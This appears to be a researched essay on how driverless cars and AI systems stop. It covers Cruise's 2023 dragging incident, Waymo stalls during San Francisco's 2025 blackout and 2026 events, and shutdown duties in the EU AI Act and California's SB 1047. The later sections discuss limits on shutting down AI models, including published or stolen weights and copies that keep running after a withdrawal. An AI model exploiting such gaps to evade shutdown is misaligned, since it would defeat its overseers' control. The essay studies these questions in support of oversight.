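On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. A California State Assembly paper uses both "suspended" and "revoked", but Cruise and the DMV's order use "suspended". Cruise could still test with human safety drivers and could seek reinstatement by showing that it had corrected the problems. The Assembly paper also describes Pony.ai's permit as revoked, while Claims Journal reports a suspension. Pony.ai was allowed to drive again by late 2022, with a safety driver.

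The order against Cruise was based on both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it, while the financial penalties concerned disclosure. In January 2024 Cruise offered $75,000 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, and the commission later approved a settlement of $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty that September for the incomplete crash reports. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The admission reflects considerably worse on the company than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion did.

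Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise never regained its California driverless permits. GM announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and by February 2025 it was clear the passenger service would not return. GM still uses some of the technology in a driver-assistance system.

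### When the diagnosis is wrong

Pony.ai's software shut itself down at a sign of error and stopped controlling the car while it was still moving. Cruise's software tried to clear the road after a collision, and so moved a car that should have stayed still. A general instruction to be more cautious would not have settled what either system should do, since the designers of both could have described their system as cautious.

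As far as their recall reports make clear, both companies corrected only how the cars diagnosed what had happened. But the cars' responses would have been poor even if the diagnoses had been right. A car that has lost its position on the map should still brake. A pedestrian struck by the side of a car may well be on the ground next to a wheel, so a car that may have struck someone shouldn't set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, whichever side it struck them with.

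It seems better to choose a response by how much harm it would do if the diagnosis were wrong. Braking under control after a false location alarm delays the car by a few seconds and might cause a rear-end collision. Waiting after a harmless scrape holds up traffic, whereas driving off after a collision misclassified as a scrape can kill somebody.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it, before it moves. He thinks a brief wait for remote assistance would be justified regardless of public pressure to keep the roads clear. In the Cruise case, the wait need not have been long, because the remote assistants connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

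The disruption from waiting is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 collisions, nearly all of them minor, and in one of them a person ends up under the car. If every car waited two minutes for someone to check, the fleet would block lanes for about 33 hours in total. That is a substantial nuisance, but it is spread over 1,000 places and is small compared with the harm of dragging someone.

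### Where staying put would fail

The simplest version of this rule would be to stay put after any contact. It would have kept Cruise's car still, but it would be dangerous in some situations. A car that another vehicle has pushed onto a railway crossing needs to get off it. On a motorway at night, a car that stays in a fast lane after a light scrape could cause a much worse collision. If the other vehicle is on fire, the passengers may need the car to move away from it.

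A rule that covers any contact would also be easy to abuse. Someone could trap a passenger by kicking the car's door to make it stop. Sensors may also register a branch or a loose bag as an impact, so engineers would have to set a threshold, and the car would again have to diagnose what had hit it.

The rule also doesn't help a car that hasn't stopped yet. After an impact at 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² travels almost 100 metres before it stops. It still has to steer while it brakes, or it could crash as Pony.ai's car did.

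A more workable rule would have the car stay still by default after a possible collision with a person, and move only when a human has checked the scene or when staying is clearly more dangerous. The exceptions should be few and specific, such as railway tracks or a fire. Even these depend on information that could be wrong. A car might use its map to tell that it is on a railway crossing, and a mislabelled map helped to set Cruise's car moving.

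Human checks can fail too. One of Cruise's remote assistants saw the pedestrian on the car's bonnet and could hear bumps, yet the remote assistance team's first report described a "minor collision". If an assistant had had to approve the pullover based on that description, they might have let the car move. The assistant would need to answer a narrower question, whether everyone near the car is accounted for, and be able to see under and around the car. If the cameras can't show those areas, someone has to check in person.

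The first Cruise support staff reached the scene 10 to 15 minutes after the crash. Firefighters and police arrived after about eight minutes and told the remote assistants to keep the car where it was. The fire department then used heavy rescue tools to lift it off the pedestrian. Such a wait is acceptable when a car has hit a person, but a company that kept its cars stopped after every scrape would need enough remote and field staff to release them.

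## Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco, 2022 to 2026

A two-minute wait after a collision is tolerable because collisions happen one at a time and in different places. But a power cut, a holiday crowd or a flood can stop many cars in the same few streets at once, and each stopped car makes the others harder to clear. San Francisco, where companies have done most of California's driverless testing, first complained about single stalled cars and later about whole fleets.

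### Cruise's stalls and the traffic cones

The city's early evidence came largely from 911 calls. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority cited them in a letter asking the state not to let Waymo run a commercial service throughout the city. The letter, which the California State Assembly quotes, describes unplanned stops in travel lanes that lasted from minutes to hours. The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because few people are about late at night and many wouldn't think to call 911 about a stationary car. The reports clustered on downtown streets, on bus routes and on the 12% of streets with over two-thirds of the city's severe and fatal crashes. Some of that clustering may be because more people were there to call.

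In August 2023 the state allowed Cruise to expand its paid service to all hours. Within days, Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV responded by getting Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. This was crude, but having fewer cars on the road would reduce such incidents whatever their cause.

In 2023, activists showed that anyone could stop a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its hood. Stopping is a defensible response, since the car can't predict what will happen if it drives off with an unexpected object there. Engineers could program it to ignore cones, but they would have to be very sure that it never ignored anything else. People can end up on the hood too, as a pedestrian briefly did that October before a Cruise car dragged her.

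A traffic cone costs a few dollars and does no damage, and one person can use cones to disable a whole row of cars. A company that receives a request by telephone can at least ask who is calling, but it cannot check the authority of someone who puts a cone on a car. Somebody must then go and remove the cone.

The consequences can be worse with a passenger inside. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) relays a man's account of sitting in a stationary Waymo for about ten minutes in May 2026 while two vandals shattered the windshield. He couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. A human driver would probably have tried to get away. The rule that a driverless car shouldn't drive at people standing close to it is almost always right, but an attacker can exploit it.

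### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits for the answer, which normally comes quickly. This worked for the first few hours of the outage, and Waymo noticed no particular trouble at the dark signals.

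The city's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments too. The San Francisco Chronicle also obtained the mayor's text messages to Waymo, and its report appears in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

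| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals fail. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo's own facilities lose power, and it starts calling cars back to the depot. |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down. |
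| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area, and repeats the message five minutes later. |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue. |
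| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day. |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive replies that the locations are clear and that all cars have pulled over or are heading back. |

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. Dispatchers couldn't help anyone else while they were on hold, and the 911 centre was handling about 40% more calls than usual.

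Waymo had reason to expect this problem. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the same hotline five times during an emergency on 8 June 2025 and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. They got one only after the mayor sent a text.

Suspending the service stopped new trips but did not clear the streets, because cars already on the road still had to finish their rides and then park or cross more dark intersections on the way to a depot. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company told its cars to pull over and then brought them back in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. This was sensible, but it takes time, and a company that waits until the streets are jammed to give the order has to carry it out in that traffic.

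### What the 1,593 stops include

Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during those 11 hours, an average of almost two each. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both report this figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area.

The state's definition covers stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that nobody can be certain a car needed help unless they review each stop. It also argues that the total is a poor measure of how its cars affect traffic, since it includes cars that were waiting in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

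Waymo's best evidence is that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. So it is fair to conclude that the cars usually handled dark signals properly.

The cars had little trouble before 5 pm, however, so the share that got stuck in the evening must have been higher than the average for the day. The average also doesn't measure the effect on traffic. If four robotaxis cross an intersection correctly and the fifth stops in the middle of it for ten minutes, all the traffic behind it is stuck, including any robotaxis.

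At two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours. The total could be much larger, but Waymo treats its detailed stoppage data as confidential, and at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The city therefore can't tell whether a car stopped for three minutes on a side street or for an hour outside a fire station.

Waymo counted only 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks. It knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four. Only the stops in these counts would clearly qualify as immobilizations under California's 2026 rules.

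The city's records are incomplete. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The agency says its staff put service ahead of paperwork, so the true number was higher. It also concedes that the harm done by the robotaxis is hard to separate from that done by the outage.

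### The queue for remote help

In a comment to Fortune (2025), the safety researcher Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He was mostly right, because each car took a cautious action that its designers had intended, and the trouble came from hundreds of cars doing so in the same few hours.

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that 500 cars ask for help at the same moment, that 50 people are on duty, and that each request takes 90 seconds. The staff can answer 50 cars every 90 seconds, so they need ten rounds:

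500 / 50 × 90 seconds = 900 seconds = 15 minutes

The average car waits a little over eight minutes for an answer, and the last car waits 15. Only the first 50 cars get an answer within two minutes. The other 450 would each be recorded as a long stop, although none needed more than a minute and a half of a person's attention.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) discloses about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, compared with ten in the example. If all 70 had answered only the 829 cars in the blackout area, and every car had sent one request at the same moment, the last car would have waited 18 minutes at 90 seconds per request.

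But 90 seconds may well be too long. Waymo told US senator Edward Markey in a letter that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" (Senator Markey's office, 2026). At ten seconds per request, 70 people could answer one request from each of 829 cars in about two minutes. A single burst of quick requests would hardly have been noticeable, so the backlog suggests that the requests kept coming, took longer than usual to answer, or both.

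The requests probably did keep coming, because a car that gets permission to cross one dark intersection may need it again at the next. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could handle 140 a minute, and 829 cars would reach that limit if each asked about once every six minutes. Above that limit, the queue grows until requests slow down. Stopped cars also disrupt traffic in ways that make other cars ask for help.

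Waymo plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected trips. When cars need help independently of one another, a busy minute in Phoenix will usually coincide with a quiet one in Los Angeles, so hiring for the average plus a margin is enough. In a blackout, many cars need help at once for the same reason, and the margin that covers an ordinary Saturday night is far too small.

Waymo may also have handled its queue of requests badly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith reports having seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and warns that these can cause spiralling delays beyond what a staff shortage would explain. Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. In a line of ten stopped cars, answering the last car's request first doesn't help because the cars ahead still block it, but a system that treats each car as a separate case would not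 prioritise the one at the front.

City politicians were more interested in where the staff were. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and at the March hearing one supervisor asked how they could assess conditions in San Francisco. Waymo answered that their location had made no difference during the blackout. This is plausible as far as delay goes, because a message typically takes 0.25 seconds to travel between a car and an assistant abroad and 0.15 seconds within the United States, a negligible difference compared with a ten-minute queue.

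### Cars that were waiting for an answer

Waymo describes remote assistance as advice that a car can use or reject, and its letter to Markey claims that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone replies. But Waymo wrote in its filing on the blackout that cars unsure about a dark signal wait until an assistant has dealt with the request. In practice, those cars needed permission to proceed and stood still until they got it.

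The letter also states that a car that loses contact with its remote assistants keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. That plan apparently didn't apply to cars in the blackout that had a working connection but no assistant free to answer. Germany's rule, which makes a car stop when its radio link breaks, would not have covered them either. A car whose request goes unanswered is in the same position as one with a broken link, so it would make sense to treat the two alike after a minute or so. The car could then cross when the way was clear, or pull over and ask from there.

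The waiting cars were also hard to classify. They had not reached a minimal risk condition, because they hadn't begun fallback, but they weren't really driving either. Smith suggests that a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, should count as level 3 instead of level 4. The case for this is strong for a ten-minute pause and weaker for a five-second one, and J3016 doesn't set a cutoff.

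### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. The mark gives cars in the region the reason the signals are dark, so they request confirmation less often.

This is a better remedy than hiring more people, because a single decision about the region replaces hundreds of identical questions. But if somebody marks the wrong region, or marks the right one too late, the mistake affects every car there. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, when it had less evidence that its cars could judge a dark intersection. It has more evidence after 7,000 crossings, and William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that cars free to proceed without the extra check could have avoided the jams.

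At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA, Waymo's other changes include more training for emergency hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency. Waymo also said it could now bring in more staff during a major incident, but did not say how many. The fire and emergency departments wanted their messages about areas to avoid to go directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to that. In January, Waymo had told the state that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking.

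The city asked the commission to require, more generally, that every company have an emergency plan that grows with its fleet and test the plan with local agencies in exercises on paper and, if the agencies ask, on the road.

### Flat batteries on 4 July 2026

A traffic jam caused the next large failure. On the evening of 4 July, crowds leaving a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge clogged the surrounding roads. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, the large park beside the bridge. Some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow truck. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) adds that Waymo's staff and the local authorities took several hours to reach and remove the stranded cars.

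An electric car's motors use almost no energy while it stands still, but a robotaxi's computers and sensors have to keep running, and so does the air conditioning if there are passengers. If these draw 3 kilowatts in total and a car enters the jam with 9 kilowatt-hours left in its battery, the battery will be flat in three hours even if the car never moves. On an ordinary evening the car would have gone to a charger long before then, but the jam prevents it from reaching one.

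J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as *stable* and stopped, and a car with a draining battery isn't quite stable. It needs power for a remote assistant to move it, for police to talk to someone through it, and for it to drive away when the road clears. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends a power reserve only for the stop itself. A car in a long jam should also keep enough energy to leave, perhaps by switching off everything it doesn't need or by pulling out of traffic while it still can.

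Many people in the area lost mobile phone service that evening. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection can't get help, and that Waymo has too few remote assistants to free 100 cars at once even when the network is working. Lost connections and large numbers of stuck cars tend to occur together, because the crowd that blocks the road also overloads the network.

Waymo was one of several causes of the gridlock. The company blamed extreme congestion, and ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026) mentions unplanned road closures. *SFMTA Apologizes as Supervisors Call For Hearing Into July 4th Traffic* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the city's transport agency apologised and took some of the responsibility. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that immobilized robotaxis had ultimately brought traffic to a standstill.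 These accounts can both be true, because the crowd and the closures slowed traffic until the robotaxis got stuck, and the stalled cars then blocked lanes and stopped the traffic completely.

Lurie asked the state for standards on driverless cars at major events and in emergencies, and wanted companies to prove before deploying that they could keep people moving. Waymo replied that it had served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches successfully.

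On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several of its cars couldn't get through streets flooded by a storm and blocked traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). There are good reasons for a car to hesitate at a flood. Earlier that year, a fault had led Waymo cars in San Antonio to drive into deeply flooded streets.

Marking a region as blacked out would not have helped on 4 July, nor would a larger energy reserve have helped in the flood. There will always be another cause to fix after it has blocked a few streets, so it would be more useful to test how many cars a company can help at once, whatever has stopped them. Waymo could do this on a quiet night by having 500 parked cars request help at the same moment and timing how long it takes to answer them all.

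## Shutdown in AI law: the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

California can judge a robotaxi's stop by where the car is and how long it stays there, but that test doesn't work for a software agent, which has no position on a road. Lawmakers who have tried to require a way to stop AI systems have written much less about what should happen after the stop. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is law but doesn't apply yet, provides for a stop button. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models.

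### The stop button in Article 14

Many of the AI Act's requirements apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or granting public benefits, and systems that form part of the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The *provider* is the company that develops the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

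The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the deployer's staff interrupt them with a stop button or "a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". The article specifies an end state, as the rules for cars do, but doesn't define "safe state".

It is unclear whether the safe state is a condition of the system alone or also of the people who depend on it. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), uses a smart insulin pump as an example in its non-binding guide to Article 14. Suppose a sensor fault makes the pump's software choose doses that are too large, and a nurse presses stop. A pump that delivers nothing can't cause an overdose, but a patient who relies on it could become dangerously ill within hours. A better safe state might be a low fixed dose, set in advance by a doctor, and an alarm.

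Stopping the aid system harms nobody in the first minute, but by the end of the month some families may be unable to pay their rent. A safe state for this system therefore probably includes someone who can process applications by hand.

The wording fits the narrow reading slightly better, since the system is what comes to a halt in a safe state. But the purpose of human oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A pump that stops without malfunctioning but leaves its patient without insulin would defeat that purpose, so the wider reading seems right.

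The provider has a lot of freedom in meeting the requirement. Its duty to enable the deployer's staff to stop the system applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it may build the stop into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. A "similar procedure" might therefore be a page of instructions for cancelling the system's passwords. A fixed rule couldn't cover both pumps and benefit claims, but the flexibility raises the same problem that Smith found in SAE's definition. If an agent keeps no record of its half-finished steps, halting at once may be the safest stop it can make. A regulator would have to decide whether to accept that or expect the safer stop that a better-designed agent could make.

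Article 14 lists the ability to reverse a system's output separately from the ability to stop it. In the earlier example of the shop whose agent pays out excessive refunds, pressing stop would not get the money back, and the article doesn't specify whether a safe state requires anyone to try to recover it. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and the shop's agent probably isn't one. It also doesn't apply directly to driverless cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle legislation.

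### A later start date

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The two main reasons given in the regulation are that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

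It also removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules, again by 2 August 2028. A safe state may be easier to define there, because an engineer can at least say which parts of a particular machine must stop moving.

A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. For example, a company that launches a job application sorting tool in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2029 without a stop function. Providers of software agents often replace the underlying model, so they may lose this exemption quickly, but they could also argue that a new model is not a significant change.

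### What the draft standards add

Companies will be able to rely on *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write to support a law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Commission has reviewed such a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

The standard for Article 14 is still a draft. Germany's standards body, DIN, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, and its clause headings match several of the gaps in the article. One clause, about a page long, is called "Safe state transition", which suggests that the draft treats the stop as a process that should end in a safe state. Three other clauses deal with a "reaction timeframe", with cases where a human can't technically intervene in real time, and with overload, which Waymo's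 staff experienced during the San Francisco blackout.

The draft's clause on reaction time is in the part about risk management, so each provider will presumably have to work out how fast its overseers need to react in the situations it has identified. A single time limit would make little sense, because a nurse may have minutes to stop an insulin pump, while an official could take a day to halt a system that pays benefits once a month.

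DIN accepted comments until 7 October 2026, but those comments may come too late to change the first edition. In 2025 the two European bodies responsible for the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025), decided that, exceptionally, they may skip the formal vote on a standard if its consultation ends favourably, and deal with the comments in the next version. If they do so here, an expert who objected in September to the page on safe states would have to wait for the second edition to see it changed. Otherwise there might be no standard by December 2027, and the EU has already postponed the law once because standards were not ready. By 2026 the bodies had finished a related standard on how companies manage quality, according to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité.

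ISO/IEC's international draft *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023) goes into more detail on how a stop works. It describes control as moving a system from one state to another, and has separate clauses for the target state, the criteria for the change and its side effects. It also covers the cost of taking control and the uncertainty on both sides while control passes from the system to a person. Ideally, this transfer stays within reasonable limits of time and complexity, causes minimal interruption, and can be tested by developers. Engineers think about a minimal risk manoeuvre in a similar way. But the draft isn't a harmonised standard, so following it gives a company no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

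### The Commission's power over models

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had a different power over *general-purpose* models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build products on. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives that date for the parts of the act without a special timetable. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office may hold talks with the provider first. If the model poses a *systemic risk* (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU) and the provider offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

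The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn under Article 93 is closer to the California DMV's power over a permit than to a stop button. Article 14 gives the deployer's staff control over the one system they are using, while a withdrawal would affect everyone in the EU who gets the model from its provider. If the Commission had the model behind the shop's agent withdrawn, the agent could lose the model after moving only half the customer records. Article 93 doesn't require the provider to give notice or let tasks finish, though the talks would be a good time to arrange both.

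A withdrawal could also leave many copies running. According to SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the act defines making a model available as supplying it, paid or free, for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A provider that offered its model as a free download would have to remove the download, but that wouldn't delete the copies people already had. Agents outside the EU could also keep running.

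Under Article 93, the Commission may also request measures to reduce risk if its evaluation of a model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. In principle, it could use this power to ask for an orderly shutdown procedure, but the article doesn't mention one.

### "Full shutdown" in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training, the model and all its *derivatives*, provided the developer controlled them. Derivatives included plain copies, copies trained a little further, and copies combined with other software.

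In most cases, whether the shutdown duty applies depends on whether the developer controls the copy of the model. If a customer uses the model through the developer's own servers, a full shutdown cuts the customer off. If the developer has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, as can anyone who steals unpublished weights. The developer would have had to report a theft or escape of the weights to California's attorney general within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, but the shutdown duty didn't extend to the stolen copy.

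The bill would have covered some of these other copies indirectly, in two ways. One was to count a company as a developer if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a downloaded model further. That company would then have needed its own ability to shut the model down.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down promptly any resources that a customer was using to train or run models, when that customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The smallest cluster in the bill's definition could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, so it would need at least a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Someone running a downloaded model on a few rented machines would have used far less computing power than that.

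### Disruption to critical infrastructure

SB 1047 required developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The bill's section on computing clusters has no such requirement, although a cluster operator that cut off a customer could cause the same disruption.

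Suppose a developer has 50,000 business customers, 40 of which use its model to help dispatch ambulances or run waterworks, and it discovers a dangerous flaw. It could cut off the others immediately and give the 40 an hour to switch to another model or to manual work. To do this, it would need to know who the 40 are and be able to disconnect customers separately. SB 1047 didn't expressly require either. It also didn't say whether a shutdown with an hour's delay for some customers would still count as "prompt", and the shutdown would not be full until that hour ended.

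Each developer would have had to plan some of this in advance, in a safety protocol describing in detail the conditions for a full shutdown and how it would meet its other obligations, presumably including this one. It would have had to publish a redacted version, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The protocol would have been the bill's most useful contribution to orderly shutdown, because a company that has to write down when it will stop a model is more likely to notice who depends on it.

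Under SB 1047, the developer would have decided whether to shut down a model. The bill proposed a state board but gave it no power to order a shutdown, and the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

### Supporters, opponents and open weights

The basic case for the bill, set out in the legislature's findings, is that without proper human control, future AI could help create new threats, including biological and nuclear weapons. The shutdown duty was modest by comparison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), companies would have had to be able to turn off models they directly controlled, an ability developers need even if the law doesn't require it.

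The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have, disclose and follow a safety policy. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the final amendments, and Elon Musk cautiously supported the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have stifled innovation.

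Models with published weights were a main point of dispute. Opponents feared that a shutdown duty would discourage companies from publishing weights, because no company can switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might disappear.

The final text largely resolves both points by limiting the shutdown to what the developer controls. The objection is stronger against other parts of the bill. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model's derivatives from posing unreasonable risks, including derivatives it didn't control. It also couldn't release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a catastrophe. Because of these duties, a cautious company might well have kept its weights private.

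But the same limit that protected open-weight developers weakened the shutdown requirement as a safety measure. If a published model proved dangerous, the developer could have complied with the bill by stopping its own service while thousands of other copies kept running. Requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights. The safety of these models therefore depends mainly on the decision to release the weights.

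### The governor's reasons

The governor's objections were about which models the bill covered. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

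The veto message mentions neither the shutdown duty nor open weights, so it is poor evidence that either was a reason for the veto. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the decision a setback for responsible AI development around the world in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

Newsom's point about use has some merit for end states, because what counts as a safe stop depends on the task, and a developer often doesn't know what its customers are doing with a model. Article 14 of the EU AI Act handles this better because it applies to a system with a known purpose. It is less helpful when the model itself is faulty, because thousands of deployers would each have to notice the fault and stop their own systems. The developer can stop all of those systems at once, so a complete law would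 need both deployer and developer stops.

### California's later law and the Seoul commitments

In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company sets its own thresholds for severe risk and promises, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risk below them. The commitments mainly cover whether to go ahead with a model. They include no procedure for stopping one that thousands of customers are already using, and each company judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold.

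### End states, deadlines and failed stops

| Text | Status | End state | Time limit for the stop | Report if a stop goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | A "safe state", undefined | None | None in the article |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Applies since August 2026 | Model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None | None in the article |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Training and operation have ceased | "Promptly" | Within 72 hours, if the failure demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe |
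| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | None | Normally within 15 days, if loss of control causes death or injury |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | None | None | None |

A shutdown can fail to stop the system, or it can stop the system and cause damage by doing so. SB 1047's reporting duty could have covered the first case, since it included critical failures of technical controls, but it would probably have missed the second. For example, if a shutdown worked as intended but left an ambulance service without its dispatch software, none of the incident types the bill listed would clearly have applied.

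The AI Act has separate rules on reporting serious incidents, which could cover either case, but they depend on how much harm results. California requires immobilization reports regardless of harm, so the DMV hears about a robotaxi stuck in a lane even if nobody was hurt. Under the AI Act, a company whose stop button regularly left benefit claims half processed might never have to tell a regulator if its staff repaired the records before anyone missed a payment.

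## Software stopped partway: Knight Capital and recent AI agents

A legal duty to stop would not have helped Knight Capital much without a clear end state. The American stockbroker's trading software went wrong on 1 August 2012, and its staff had no agreed point at which to disconnect it. When the trading stopped, the company still held billions of dollars of positions it had never meant to take.

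### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, the trouble began with code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

Knight's order router took customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until each parent order was filled. An old router function called Power Peg was still on the servers. Power Peg had relied on code that counted the shares already traded to determine when to stop. Knight moved that code in 2005 and never tested Power Peg again.

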